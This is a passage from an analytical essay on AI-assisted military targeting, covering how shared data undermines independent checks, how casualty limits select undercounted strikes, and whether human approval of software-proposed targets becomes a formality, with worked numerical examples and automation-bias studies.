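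*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software assurance, argues that people and models learn in different ways and tend to fail on different things, even though people also share textbooks and habits. It cites experiments with images altered slightly to fool a classifier. Alterations that reliably fool one model often fool others, but they affect human observers only under severe time limits, and then much less. This is a good reason to have a person, rather than a second model, review a model's suggestions, and to give that person time. Human review does not help when the person and the model both rely on the same outdated entry.

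Adding software can also lengthen the chain without adding a check. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes AI-assisted targeting as a series of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws (Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*). She cites an example from an AP investigation of Israel's use of language models, in which a program translating intercepted Arabic mistranslated a word like "payment" as "payload", which put people on a target list. Someone caught that error, but a later program that scored only the translated text could not have, because the mistake was visible only in the original Arabic.

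### When each stage assumes that another has checked

Checks can also fail together because the people doing them rely on one another. In the Belgrade case, the staff who approved targets asked whether the arms agency was a legitimate target, how striking it would serve the campaign's aims and what damage a strike might cause. They did not ask whether the building was the arms agency. Hamre told Congress that this was normal, since staff at the approval stage assume that earlier staff have located the target properly. He thought senior officers would have questioned the location if the target folder had described how the CIA found it.

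The US method for estimating civilian casualties has the same reliance built in. That reliance can also extend to software. For example, some US staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence.

Each of these assumptions is reasonable on its own, because a commander cannot repeat every measurement and an organisation divides up work so that people can trust what they receive. Problems arise when the people at each of two stages treat the other stage as the main safeguard and put in less effort than they would if theirs were the only check.

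The earlier model shows roughly how much less careful each check would have to become before the second one was useless. One careful check with a 20 percent miss rate lets through 10 of 50 wrong entries. Two fully independent checks let through as many if each misses about 45 percent, but with a β of 0.75, each needs to miss only 26 percent. So when two checks share most of their data, a slight loss of care at each stage can cancel the benefit of having a second one.

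Hamre suggested that target folders describe how each target was located, with stricter standards for city offices than for large, distinctive sites such as oil refineries. Tenet said that in future conflicts the United States would also ask other governments where their buildings were. Those governments know their embassies' addresses without relying on American databases.

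## Why does a casualty limit let through strikes whose harm is underestimated?

An estimate can fall below a casualty limit because few civilians are in danger or because it undercounts them. A commander who looks only at the number cannot tell which, so the approved strikes include a disproportionate share of undercounts. This happens even if the estimates are right on average and their errors are independent, unlike the shared errors in Belgrade and Minab.

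### A list of 1,000 buildings

Suppose software proposes 1,000 buildings as targets. Half hold 10 civilians each, half hold 30, and a strike would kill everyone inside. The program that estimates occupancy is wrong one time in five, reporting 30 for a building that holds 10 or 10 for a building that holds 30. Commanders refuse any strike with an estimate above 20.

| People inside | Estimate | Buildings | Decision | Deaths predicted | People present |
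|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 400 | Approved | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 30 | 10 | 100 | Approved | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 30 | 100 | Refused | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 30 | 400 | Refused | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Whole list | | 1,000 | | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The 500 approved buildings hold 7,000 people, 40 percent more than the 5,000 predicted. An auditor who compared the totals for the whole list would find no error, because overestimates for the refused buildings offset the underestimates for the approved ones.

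One approved strike in five hits a building with 30 people, well over the limit. But the average death toll is 14, so a commander who saw only the average would think the limit was working. In this example, the percentage by which deaths exceed the prediction is always twice the program's error rate. If the program were wrong one time in 20, the approved strikes would kill 10 percent more people than predicted, and if it were wrong three times in ten, 60 percent more.

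The limit still does some good. Without it, 500 buildings picked at random from the list would hold about 10,000 people.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a closely related effect in decision analysis. People who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased, because this choice favours overestimated options as well as good ones. Similarly, the lowest bid for a building contract often comes from the builder who most underestimated the cost.

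A casualty limit approves every strike whose estimated harm is within the limit, not just the one with the lowest estimate. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, describes this version of the bias and considers it the most general. Marks writes about investments that pass because their estimated value is high enough, whereas a strike passes because its estimated harm is low enough.

The effect can be large even when the choice is usually right. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their own simulation of three options after a reader found a mistake in it. If the three are equally good, the true value of the chosen one falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimating error. If their true values lie two standard deviations apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 92 percent of the time, but the average shortfall is still 0.21, about four times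 the figure in the original paper. As Andrew Gelman's *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out, the choice itself need not be bad, but it is a mistake to believe the estimate that led to it.

Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate by combining it with what analysts already know about typical values and likely errors. In the list of 1,000 buildings, those with an estimate of 10 hold 14 people on average, and those with an estimate of 30 hold 26. An analyst who knew the error rate would report 14 and 26 instead. The predicted toll for the approved strikes would then be 7,000, which is correct, but the same 500 buildings would still pass a limit of 20. The commander would know the likely toll but would still have to decide whether to accept it.

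It can change which strikes pass when some estimates are more reliable than others. If both the true numbers and the errors follow bell curves, the corrected figure is:

corrected estimate = average + (estimate − average) × V ÷ (V + E)

Here V is the variance of the true numbers across houses, and E is the variance of the estimating errors. Suppose houses in a district hold 20 people on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so V is 100. An old list of residents gives 8 people for one house, with a standard error of 10 (E = 100). A week of observation gives 12 for another, with a standard error of 3 (E = 9). The corrected figures are 14 and about 12.7. The second house is therefore probably safer to strike, even though its original estimate was higher, and only its corrected figure would pass a limit of 13.

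The formula also shows why a strict limit makes the raw estimates less trustworthy. With the old list, correction raises an estimate of 16 by only 2, but an estimate of 8 by 6. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe the same pattern in online experiments, where the bias grows with the noise in the data and with the selection threshold. A stricter limit still tends to select emptier houses, but they are less empty than estimated.

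### Why an accurate model is not enough

A military's model may be unreliable even if it has passed its tests. In a civilian study, *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the assignment of refugees to cities. They built the simulation so that no method of assignment could raise expected employment above what random assignment would achieve. The estimated gains were still around 60 percent under the usual evaluation method, which uses a model both to choose the assignments and to predict their results.

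Bastani and colleagues argue that a model can be accurate, stable and well calibrated on past data and still mislead in this way, because a new policy makes choices for which the past data are a poor guide. Of the 55 papers they found that reported improvements from such decisions, 53 relied on a model for the evaluation, and 35 of those used the same model to make the decisions and to evaluate them. Software that searched for targets, weapons and hours with a low predicted toll, and then reported that prediction to the commander, would also be using one model for both. The refugee study did not involve air strikes, so its 60 percent figure cannot be applied to them. Its warning about past data is still relevant, because a model of how many people live in a house in peacetime may be excellent and still fail once families start sheltering with relatives.

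Data from earlier strikes would help, but they cover only approved targets. Antler and Bachi, in *Naive Calibration*, study decision-makers who correct their estimates with data that their own choices have shaped. If analysts in the example learned that approved strikes killed 40 percent more people than predicted, they might raise every estimate by 40 percent. The estimates for approved buildings would then be correct at 14, but those for refused buildings would rise from 30 to 42, although these buildings hold 26 people on average.

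### How large the effect might be

The 40 percent figure comes from invented numbers. To calculate the excess in a real campaign, a researcher would need predicted and actual deaths for each strike, and no public record lists them for Gaza or Iran. The officers who criticised the occupancy model in Gaza gave no error rate for it.

The effect also depends on the direction of the errors. If the program sometimes estimated 30 for a building with 10 people but never 10 for a building with 30, 400 strikes would pass, with 4,000 deaths predicted and 4,000 people present. A military can aim for this by building caution into its method. The US method includes caution for close neighbouring buildings, but not for the target itself, whose occupants it normally leaves out. Defense Daily quotes an argument that a better model would give commanders more freedom to strike where the US method overestimates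 casualties, and that recalibration could also correct underestimates.

Errors that cluster can do much more damage than random ones. Imagine ten neighbourhoods with 100 buildings each and 30 people in every building. The program is right about nine of them but wrongly records that most people have left the tenth, so it reports 10 people in each building there. Its total for the whole list is only about 7 percent too low, but with a limit of 20 predicted deaths per strike, every approved strike falls on the tenth neighbourhood. The program predicts 1,000 deaths there, where 3,000 people are present.

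This could happen with the program reportedly used in Gaza, which applied one evacuation rate to a whole neighbourhood. If that rate was too high, houses across the area would look emptier than they were, and more strikes there would pass the limit.

### When another target is always waiting

How much a casualty limit restrains a campaign depends on whether other targets can replace the ones it rules out. Suppose the air force can carry out 500 strikes and about half of all proposed buildings pass the limit. If analysts have found only 500 buildings, about 250 pass, and the air force can carry out only about half of its strikes. If software has supplied 1,000, about 500 pass, which is enough for all of them.

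| Situation | Strikes | Deaths predicted | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 candidates, no limit | 500 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 500 candidates, limit of 20 | 250 | 2,500 | 3,500 |
| 1,000 candidates, limit of 20 | 500 | 5,000 | 7,000 |

The limit halves the number of strikes with the short list, but with the long list it only changes which buildings the air force hits. Planners who believe the estimates would think the limit had halved the death toll, when the actual reduction was 30 percent.

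A longer list lets more undercounted buildings pass, but it does not by itself raise the 40 percent excess, because each building faces the same test. The percentage also grows if planners start with the lowest estimates, since a longer list contains more extreme errors. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook passage in which the best-looking of 30 equal options falls short of its estimate by about two standard deviations of the estimates on average, compared with 0.85 for the best-looking of three. The estimates may also get worse if analysts have less time for each building. At an error rate of three in ten, the 500 strikes in the example would kill 8,000 people, although the prediction would still be 5,000.

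Officers in Gaza reportedly had tens of thousands of names in reserve. Abraham quotes one of them, B., recalling the demand "Bring us more targets".

If a program puts people on a target list because they score above a cut-off, the list will include a disproportionate share of people whose scores are too high. When a strike on someone from that list then passes the casualty limit, its military benefit is likely to be less certain than the score suggests, and its civilian toll higher than estimated. One of Abraham's sources said of Lavender's identifications that mistakes "were treated statistically", but an error rate measured across a whole list is a poor guide to the error rate among the names that pass a further filter, such as a casualty limit.

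### Who gets a second look

Militaries tend to give high estimates more attention than low ones. Under the US method, analysts rework an estimate or send it to a more senior commander only if it is high. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, strikes with more than 30 estimated civilian casualties reportedly needed the personal approval of the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, according to a Human Rights Watch account reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). According to a Senate question quoted in a Common Dreams opinion piece, *How many civilian deaths are acceptable* (2009), the threshold was 50 and Rumsfeld had approved over 50 such strikes.

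Senior people reasonably examine the strikes that look worst, so the second look goes to buildings whose estimates are more likely to be too high, and nobody rechecks the ones whose estimates are too low. In the example, suppose staff have time for 500 new estimates, each independent of the first and with the same one-in-five error rate. A strike goes ahead if its latest estimate is under 20.

| Staff re-estimate | Strikes approved | Deaths predicted | Actual deaths | Excess |
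|---|---|---|---|---|
| No buildings | 500 | 5,000 | 7,000 | 40% |
| The 500 refused | 660 | 6,600 | 10,200 | 55% |
| The 500 approved | 340 | 3,400 | 3,800 | 12% |

Checking refused strikes again makes the problem worse because it gives 400 crowded buildings another chance to pass by mistake, and 80 of them do. Changing the plan to use a smaller bomb or strike at night may actually reduce the deaths, but repeating an uncertain count until it is low enough only makes a mistaken approval more likely.

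The benefit of checking approvals depends on using new information rather than repeating the first calculation. Statisticians do something similar in cross-fitting, which uses one part of the data to choose an option and another to estimate its value. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several corrections for online experiments and found that cross-fitting removed bias best when the options were similar, while uncorrected estimates did best when the options were far apart. No method was best on every measure, partly because corrections that reduce bias can make an estimate less precise.

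### A limit per strike and a limit on the total

A limit of 20 deaths per strike does not limit the total deaths in a campaign. If 500 strikes each have an estimate of exactly 20, all of them comply and the expected total is 10,000 deaths. In the list of 1,000 buildings, the approved strikes had an expected total of 5,000 deaths and an actual total of 7,000. Twice as many strikes would double both figures without breaking the rule.

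A cumulative limit caps the total expected deaths from all strikes in a day or a week. If the limit were 500 a day, commanders in the example could approve 50 strikes a day at 10 expected deaths each, so the 500 strikes would take ten days. The estimates would still be too low, and about 700 people would die each day rather than 500. But staff would have a chance to discover this after the first 50 strikes and correct the estimates before the other 450.

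Such limits exist. Common Dreams, summarising The New York Times's investigation, reports that an Israeli order of 8 October 2023 allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. It describes the order as removing an earlier limit.

A cumulative limit could block an important strike late in the day because less important ones had used up the allowance. Commanders might also come to see the allowance as a number of deaths they were entitled to cause. The limit also gives planners a reason to choose the targets with the lowest estimates, which is how the optimizer's curse arises.

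The law of armed conflict doesn't limit total civilian deaths either, because its proportionality rule applies to each attack separately. *Strategic Proportionality* (Lubell and Cohen, 2020) points out that every attack in a war could satisfy this rule while the civilian deaths add up to an intolerable number. A separate body of law governs the decision to go to war, but many lawyers apply it mainly to the start of a conflict, and it is unclear how far it covers wars against armed groups. Lubell and Cohen propose that states keep weighing the overall harm against their strategic aims for as long as the fighting lasts. They present this as a rule the law should develop, not one that already binds commanders.

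## When does human approval become a formality?

The US and Israeli militaries both answer critics of targeting software by saying that people make the final decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). He added that AI tools can cut processes from hours or days to seconds. Both claims can be true, but they don't show how much the person contributes in those seconds.

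Approval is a formality if the same strikes would have gone ahead without it. Carelessness or haste can cause this, but even a conscientious approver may make no difference, for example if everything on the screen repeats a single old label or if a refusal has no effect.

### What an approver has to decide

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that expands on the Geneva Conventions, requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. The United States has not joined the treaty, but the lawyers writing in Just Security regard this article as binding as customary law. What is feasible depends on the time, resources and conditions at hand. The article also requires constant care to spare civilians during planning, approval and execution. Under another article, if it is unclear whether a school or a house is serving a military purpose,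 the attacker must presume that it is not.

Before the casualty figure matters, an approver must decide whether the target is a military one, whether another weapon, hour or method would spare the people nearby, and, if some harm is still likely, whether it would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

Nobody can calculate the answer to the last question, because deaths and military advantage have no common unit. Suppose the estimate for the drone workshop is eight civilian casualties. Given that estimate, a commander who knows that the militia will launch its drones tomorrow may reasonably approve the strike, while one who knows that the militia is about to abandon the building may reasonably refuse it.

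Lawyers judge a decision to attack by what a reasonable commander, acting in good faith on the information available at the time, could have concluded. This standard leaves room for disagreement and protects people who make honest mistakes. The US military accepts an attack based on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful. But a sincere belief is not enough if it was unreasonable to hold it without checking.

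Under US doctrine, targeting officers, military lawyers and the commander share the duty to verify targets. *Just Security* points out that a lawyer who reviewed the Minab strike using the DIA's old classification would not have found the mistake. Such a review can be complete on paper without anyone checking whether the classification is still correct.

Lawyers disagree about what an approver risks by signing without checking. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo explains that failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness. She thinks the failures at Minab were so plain that it would be hard to argue that those responsible did not at least accept the risk. According to *Just Security*, an error caused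 by an old database entry falls well short of intent if nobody involved knew the building was a school. It considers a US court martial for dereliction of duty more realistic, since prosecutors would have to prove only that someone culpably neglected a known duty.

### When the estimate replaces the judgement

Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, argues that targeting software can push this judgement aside while leaving a person formally in charge. A commander who opens such a program may see a ranked list of targets, a recommended weapon and a casualty figure. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that people who should question the intelligence end up ratifying a result instead. The program has already selected what they see and how they see it. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), which Dorsey wrote with Luke Moffett, adds that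 people are less likely to contest such results because they perceive the software as neutral and objective.

A number is especially hard to set aside because people tend to stay close to the first figure they see, which psychologists call "anchoring." A commander who sees an estimate of eight deaths before thinking about the building is likely to consider whether eight deaths are acceptable, and less likely to ask who lives there or whether a night strike would spare them. Dorsey and Moffett see the same habit in states. They say states go straight to proportionality and accept some civilian harm, when they should first take the slower steps that might avoid it.

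Woodcock and Dorsey defend the pauses in a process that engineers usually treat as waste, because people use them to verify, doubt and consider the law. They also fear that if every military works at high speed, the law's effect could gradually change. A check that takes an hour may stop counting as feasible, and mistakes that result from skipping it may start to look reasonable.

Automation could also leave commanders with less of an excuse for skipping checks, because comparing an old photograph with a new one becomes feasible when software can do it in seconds. Bo similarly argues that Maven-type platforms can flag how recent the data are, and that failing to set them up to do so would itself breach the duty to take precautions.

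The main reply to Dorsey is that commanders have always relied on other people's estimates. Staff officers measure floor areas and count residents, and the general signs off after seeing the result on a slide. If software makes these estimates more accurately, relying on it is at least as reasonable.

There is some evidence that a short human review of machine work can be good enough. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) describes an experiment from around 2002 with CADET, a program that drafted military plans in under two minutes. A retired US Army officer then spent about 20 minutes reviewing and editing each draft. Teams of four or five officers needed three to four hours for the same product, or about 16 person-hours. Nine serving officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded both sets of plans and gave them essentially the same marks. But they were judging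 the quality of plans for five scenarios, which is a different task from spotting a false fact, such as a school labelled as a barracks.

Software can also give people more time for analysis. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Washington think tank CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, as saying that staff used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If those figures are literally true, a program that did all the gathering would let the same people handle 33 times as many targets and think about each one for just as long. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour.

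The same article cites an official who credits computer vision, which recognises objects in images, with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. If the two gains multiply, targeting became fifty times faster, which is more than the time saved on gathering could explain. But these are loose remarks by two different people, so they cannot show that analysis got shorter. Testing that would require measuring the minutes of analysis each target received before and after Maven.

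The reply to Dorsey is strong on the estimate. A commander may rely on a sound count of the people near the target, just as a pilot relies on a fuel gauge. The count is sound only if someone has measured the program's errors on similar targets and the commander knows the result and the age of the data. The reply is much weaker on the decision that follows, because even a perfect count cannot show whether eight deaths would be excessive.

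### Twenty minutes or twenty seconds

Reviewing 1,000 targets takes 333 hours at 20 minutes each, but less than six hours at 20 seconds each. One officer gave the 20-second figure for vetting a name in Gaza, though it is disputed.

US forces are aiming to make targeting decisions at very high rates. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 staff instead of more than 2,000. Army leaders then hoped that units could make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. In May 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency still described this as a goal, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Dorsey and Moffett write that CENTCOM claimed to be generating 1,000 targets an hour in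 Iran, but the earlier sources show only that 1,000 decisions an hour was a goal.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards. She also said that the ability to cross-check was eroding.

The table shows how many reviewers each workload would require. It assumes 12-hour shifts, except in the last row, where all reviewers work during the same hour. The figure of 340 a day comes from the strike total that Klare cites for Iran.

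| Workload | Hours at 20 minutes each | Reviewers | Hours at 20 seconds each | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 in a day (average in Iran) | 113 | 10 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 1,000 in a day (first day in Iran) | 333 | 28 | 5.6 | 1 |
| 5,000 in a day (capacity reported by Manson) | 1,667 | 139 | 28 | 3 |
| 1,000 in an hour (the Army's goal) | 333 | 334 | 5.6 | 6 |

Ten or even 28 reviewers is a small number for a headquarters running a war. At the rates seen in Iran, whether every target could get a 20-minute review therefore depended mostly on staffing, and also on when the work started. One person working 12 hours a day for the four weeks before the attack could have spent 20 minutes on each of the first 1,000 targets.

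Adding reviewers is harder when the decision belongs to one commander. Someone who approves 1,000 strikes in a 12-hour day has 43 seconds for each. The commander can delegate, but 28 approvers will not all apply the same threshold for approval. They may also lose track of the strikes' combined effect across a city.

Probasco does not say how many people would share the 1,000 decisions an hour. In a cell of 20, each person would make one every 72 seconds. A commander who confirmed all 1,000 would have 3.6 seconds for each. Some dismissals take only a glance, which would leave more time for the other decisions.

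Even on its busiest recorded day supporting Ukraine, the 18th Airborne Corps worked far more slowly. It passed on 267 possible targets that day, or about 11 an hour, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. If 20 people each worked 12 hours, a guess based on the size of the exercise cell, they handled roughly one target per analyst-hour. The Americans supplied locations and the Ukrainians decided whether to fire, so this was not a rate of approved strikes.

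### Trusting an output, trusting a silence

Even an approver who has time to check a machine's output may not do so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without looking for contrary evidence. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong output, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because no alert came.

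Suppose a program labels the apartment block beside the workshop as a warehouse. An analyst makes an error of commission by accepting that label despite having a photograph of washing on the balconies. The program might also find no schools nearby because the local school is missing from its data. If the analyst would normally check a street map but sees no need to after that result, that is an error of omission.

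An officer in Manson's book described agreeing with an algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This shows how fast a person can approve a machine's findings, but not that any of them were wrong. When the algorithm misses something, there is even less of a record, because the analyst has nothing to accept or reject.

Finding the errors that software misses is tedious. A list of 1,000 targets might contain 50 wrong entries. If the software flags 50 targets and 40 of those are wrong, the other ten wrong entries are among the 950 unflagged targets. A reviewer would have to examine about 95 of those to find one mistake, and many people would stop looking after a few dozen correct entries.

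### What the experiments found

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. The participants were 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. They had to decide from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and only 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

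In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in training. Whether the advice was right was random. Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time when they could.

The estimated chance that participants switched to the AI's answer was 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with a little more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. Participants who had got every practice round right switched 18 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25 percent for those who had got none right.

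People deferred most often to a human analyst with extensive training, but when the adviser was still in training, they were more likely to follow the AI than a human. They also switched slightly more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft.

Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up study, therefore looked at whether people followed wrong advice. In May 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

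| Outcome, as a share of the rounds analysed | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Did not follow correct AI advice | 44.4% (229) | 45.1% (718) |

These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the researchers estimate that cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time and members of the public about 18 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, attitudes to AI and practice scores. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing, which suggests they considered its reliability.

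Training may explain the difference, but the study cannot prove it. The public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. They also averaged 52 percent in the practice rounds, close to guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The cadets averaged 77 percent. The adjustment for practice scores deals with part of this problem. The cadets were also students looking at pictures of aircraft, with no commander waiting and no list of targets to finish.

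The second row of the table probably overstates how widespread distrust of the machine was, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion. They write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets, each with five easier rounds and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, would have had about 524 rounds with advice of any kind, almost exactly the 516 in the table. The count therefore seems to include many people who were already right, agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

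The experiment also tested only errors of commission. Participants could not revise their answers in the rounds without advice, so the researchers could not measure what people do when a system gives none. Neither study measures errors of omission, which matter most when a record is outdated and nobody has flagged it.

### When people distrust the machine

Reports from the field contain clearer cases of distrust. Project Maven's first algorithms went to Somalia, where they drew boxes around objects in drone video. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson said that the boxes flickered and marked everything, and that the analysts quickly stopped using them. According to Kraus, the operators disconnected the software, and even after they began to find some use for it, more than half of its detections were wrong. Ignoring the software was sensible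 at first, but later, during a live raid, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom the human analysts had all missed.

Civilians can also die when people reject a machine's correct output. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the output under extreme stress.

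Operators may watch a better tool less closely. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of earlier research, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose 20 percent of an early program's targets are wrong and wary analysts catch nine in ten of the errors, leaving 2 percent wrong after review. An improved version gets only 4 percent wrong, but the analysts now trust it and catch four in ten of the errors, leaving 2.4 percent wrong. These invented numbers show how a more accurate program can lead to slightly more bad strikes.

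### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the shootdowns partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its "identification friend or foe" system, which should have distinguished friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The established practice was to default to the automated settings, which made it easier for the error to lead to a launch.

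That practice suggests that operators may also follow the system because their organisation expects them to, a cause the experiments leave out. If a unit's routine is to follow the system unless there is a clear reason not to, an operator who does so may have no personal bias at all, because the organisation has already decided how much to trust the machine. Kahn and colleagues make the same point about procedures that tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Better training for individual officers would do little to correct such a rule.

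A Patriot crew that takes time to check the machine's answer may die if the object is a missile. Planners who can choose when to strike a fixed building rarely face that danger, so they have a weaker case for making the machine's answer the default.

### Telling approval from a stamp

A military can use its own records and deliberate tests to find out whether its approvers change anything, even though outsiders cannot see whether an approver is thinking.

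The rejection rate is an obvious first test of whether approval has become a formality. If 5 percent of a list is wrong and an approver catches four in five of the errors, the approver should reject about 4 percent of targets and would approve 100 in a row only about 2 percent of the time. A run of 100 approvals would therefore suggest that the list has fewer errors than assumed or that the approver catches fewer of them.

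A healthy-looking rejection rate is weak evidence by itself that an approver is reviewing targets carefully. If 50 of 1,000 targets are errors, someone who rejects 40 targets at random will have a rejection rate of 4 percent but catch only about two of the errors. Investigators need to know which targets the approver rejected, why, and whether those targets came back later with new evidence or only new wording.

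The time spent on each case is easy to record, but the average can be misleading. An approver who spends two hours on each of ten difficult targets and 20 seconds on each of 990 others averages about a minute and a half per target. It is more useful to check whether the time varies with the difficulty of the case, and whether it is long enough for a person to open the photographs and read the main report. A long delay may mean only that the file was waiting in a queue.

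Approvers also need access to the evidence behind the summary. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on moral responsibility in teams of people and AI, includes the argument that a human would have to audit an AI's decision steps and reasoning to vouch for its output. An approver should at least be able to open the dated image, see who identified the building and when, and find any report that contradicts the label. If the approver can see only a score and a red symbol, the signature confirms little more than that the software produced them. Access logs would record how often approvers open the evidence.

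An approver's power to stop a strike depends on whether the strike waits if they do not answer in time, whether a superior can overrule a refusal without giving a reason, and whether a low approval count harms their career. In the Minab case, senior commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data, so whoever wrote them could not delay the strike. A military could check how many refusals and warnings in the past month delayed an attack.

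The most direct test is for supervisors to mix a few targets they know to be wrong into the ordinary flow and count how many the approver catches. If the approver catches 16 of 20, the detection rate is about 80 percent. If the same person has also correctly rejected 40 wrong targets that were not planted, the list probably contained about 50 such errors, and about ten are still on it. Even a perfect score on 20 planted errors would not rule out a substantial miss rate, because an approver who misses 14 percent of errors would still catch all 20 about one time in 20.

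The estimate depends on which errors supervisors plant. Approvers may easily catch a mistyped coordinate that puts a barracks in the sea but miss a school still coded as a military site. Supervisors should therefore include outdated labels and withhold the software's usual warning for some of them, which also tests for errors of omission, where approvers miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. Every planted target needs a separate block that prevents a strike even if the approver says yes.

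## Has AI-assisted targeting reduced or increased civilian harm?

No published data settle whether strikes planned with software kill fewer civilians than strikes planned without it. Testing approvers with planted errors can measure how many mistakes they catch, but not the effect on civilian deaths. Militaries and companies give reasons to expect fewer deaths, but no casualty figures to support them. The most direct comparison comes from Somalia, where civilian deaths rose after the US military introduced Maven, but the United States had also just loosened its rules for strikes there.

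### Why software might save lives

The best argument for the software is that it can check more information about each target. Suppose a clinic opened last month and appears only in an aid group's report. Palantir's engineers told Air & Space Forces Magazine that staff working manually can hardly ever use such material, because there is too much of it and too little time. A program could search it equally thoroughly for every target, whereas an analyst at the end of a 12-hour shift might skip a step. In June 2025 a US Air Force training squadron tested a tool that makes recommendations to teams handling targets that appear suddenly, partly to reduce the teams' mental workload.

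The evidence for these benefits is thin. Palantir showed its tools at a trade event and the squadron described the purpose of its test, but neither gave results from real strikes. Lewis and Ilachinski based their study on real deaths. It is a good guide to what militaries should build, but it cannot show that any existing military system works.

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, said the United States can now target "more precisely, more accurately, more quickly", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO* (2026). Shyam Sankar, the company's chief technology officer, said AI had made the war in Iran "substantially more productive" (Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026)), which is a claim about output. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that by November the company was emphasising civilian protection. The Israeli military says its tools make analysis more accurate,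 but it has published no error rates or casualty figures for individual strikes.

David Deptula, a retired US general, calls tools that look for civilians near a target "very, very useful". He also argues that hesitation gets people killed. Early in the war in Afghanistan, restrictive rules led the United States to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and Deptula asks how many people died as a result. But he says he would not use these tools when striking an invasion fleet or a buried command post in a much faster war with China. If other commanders agree, the fastest campaigns would lack these checks.

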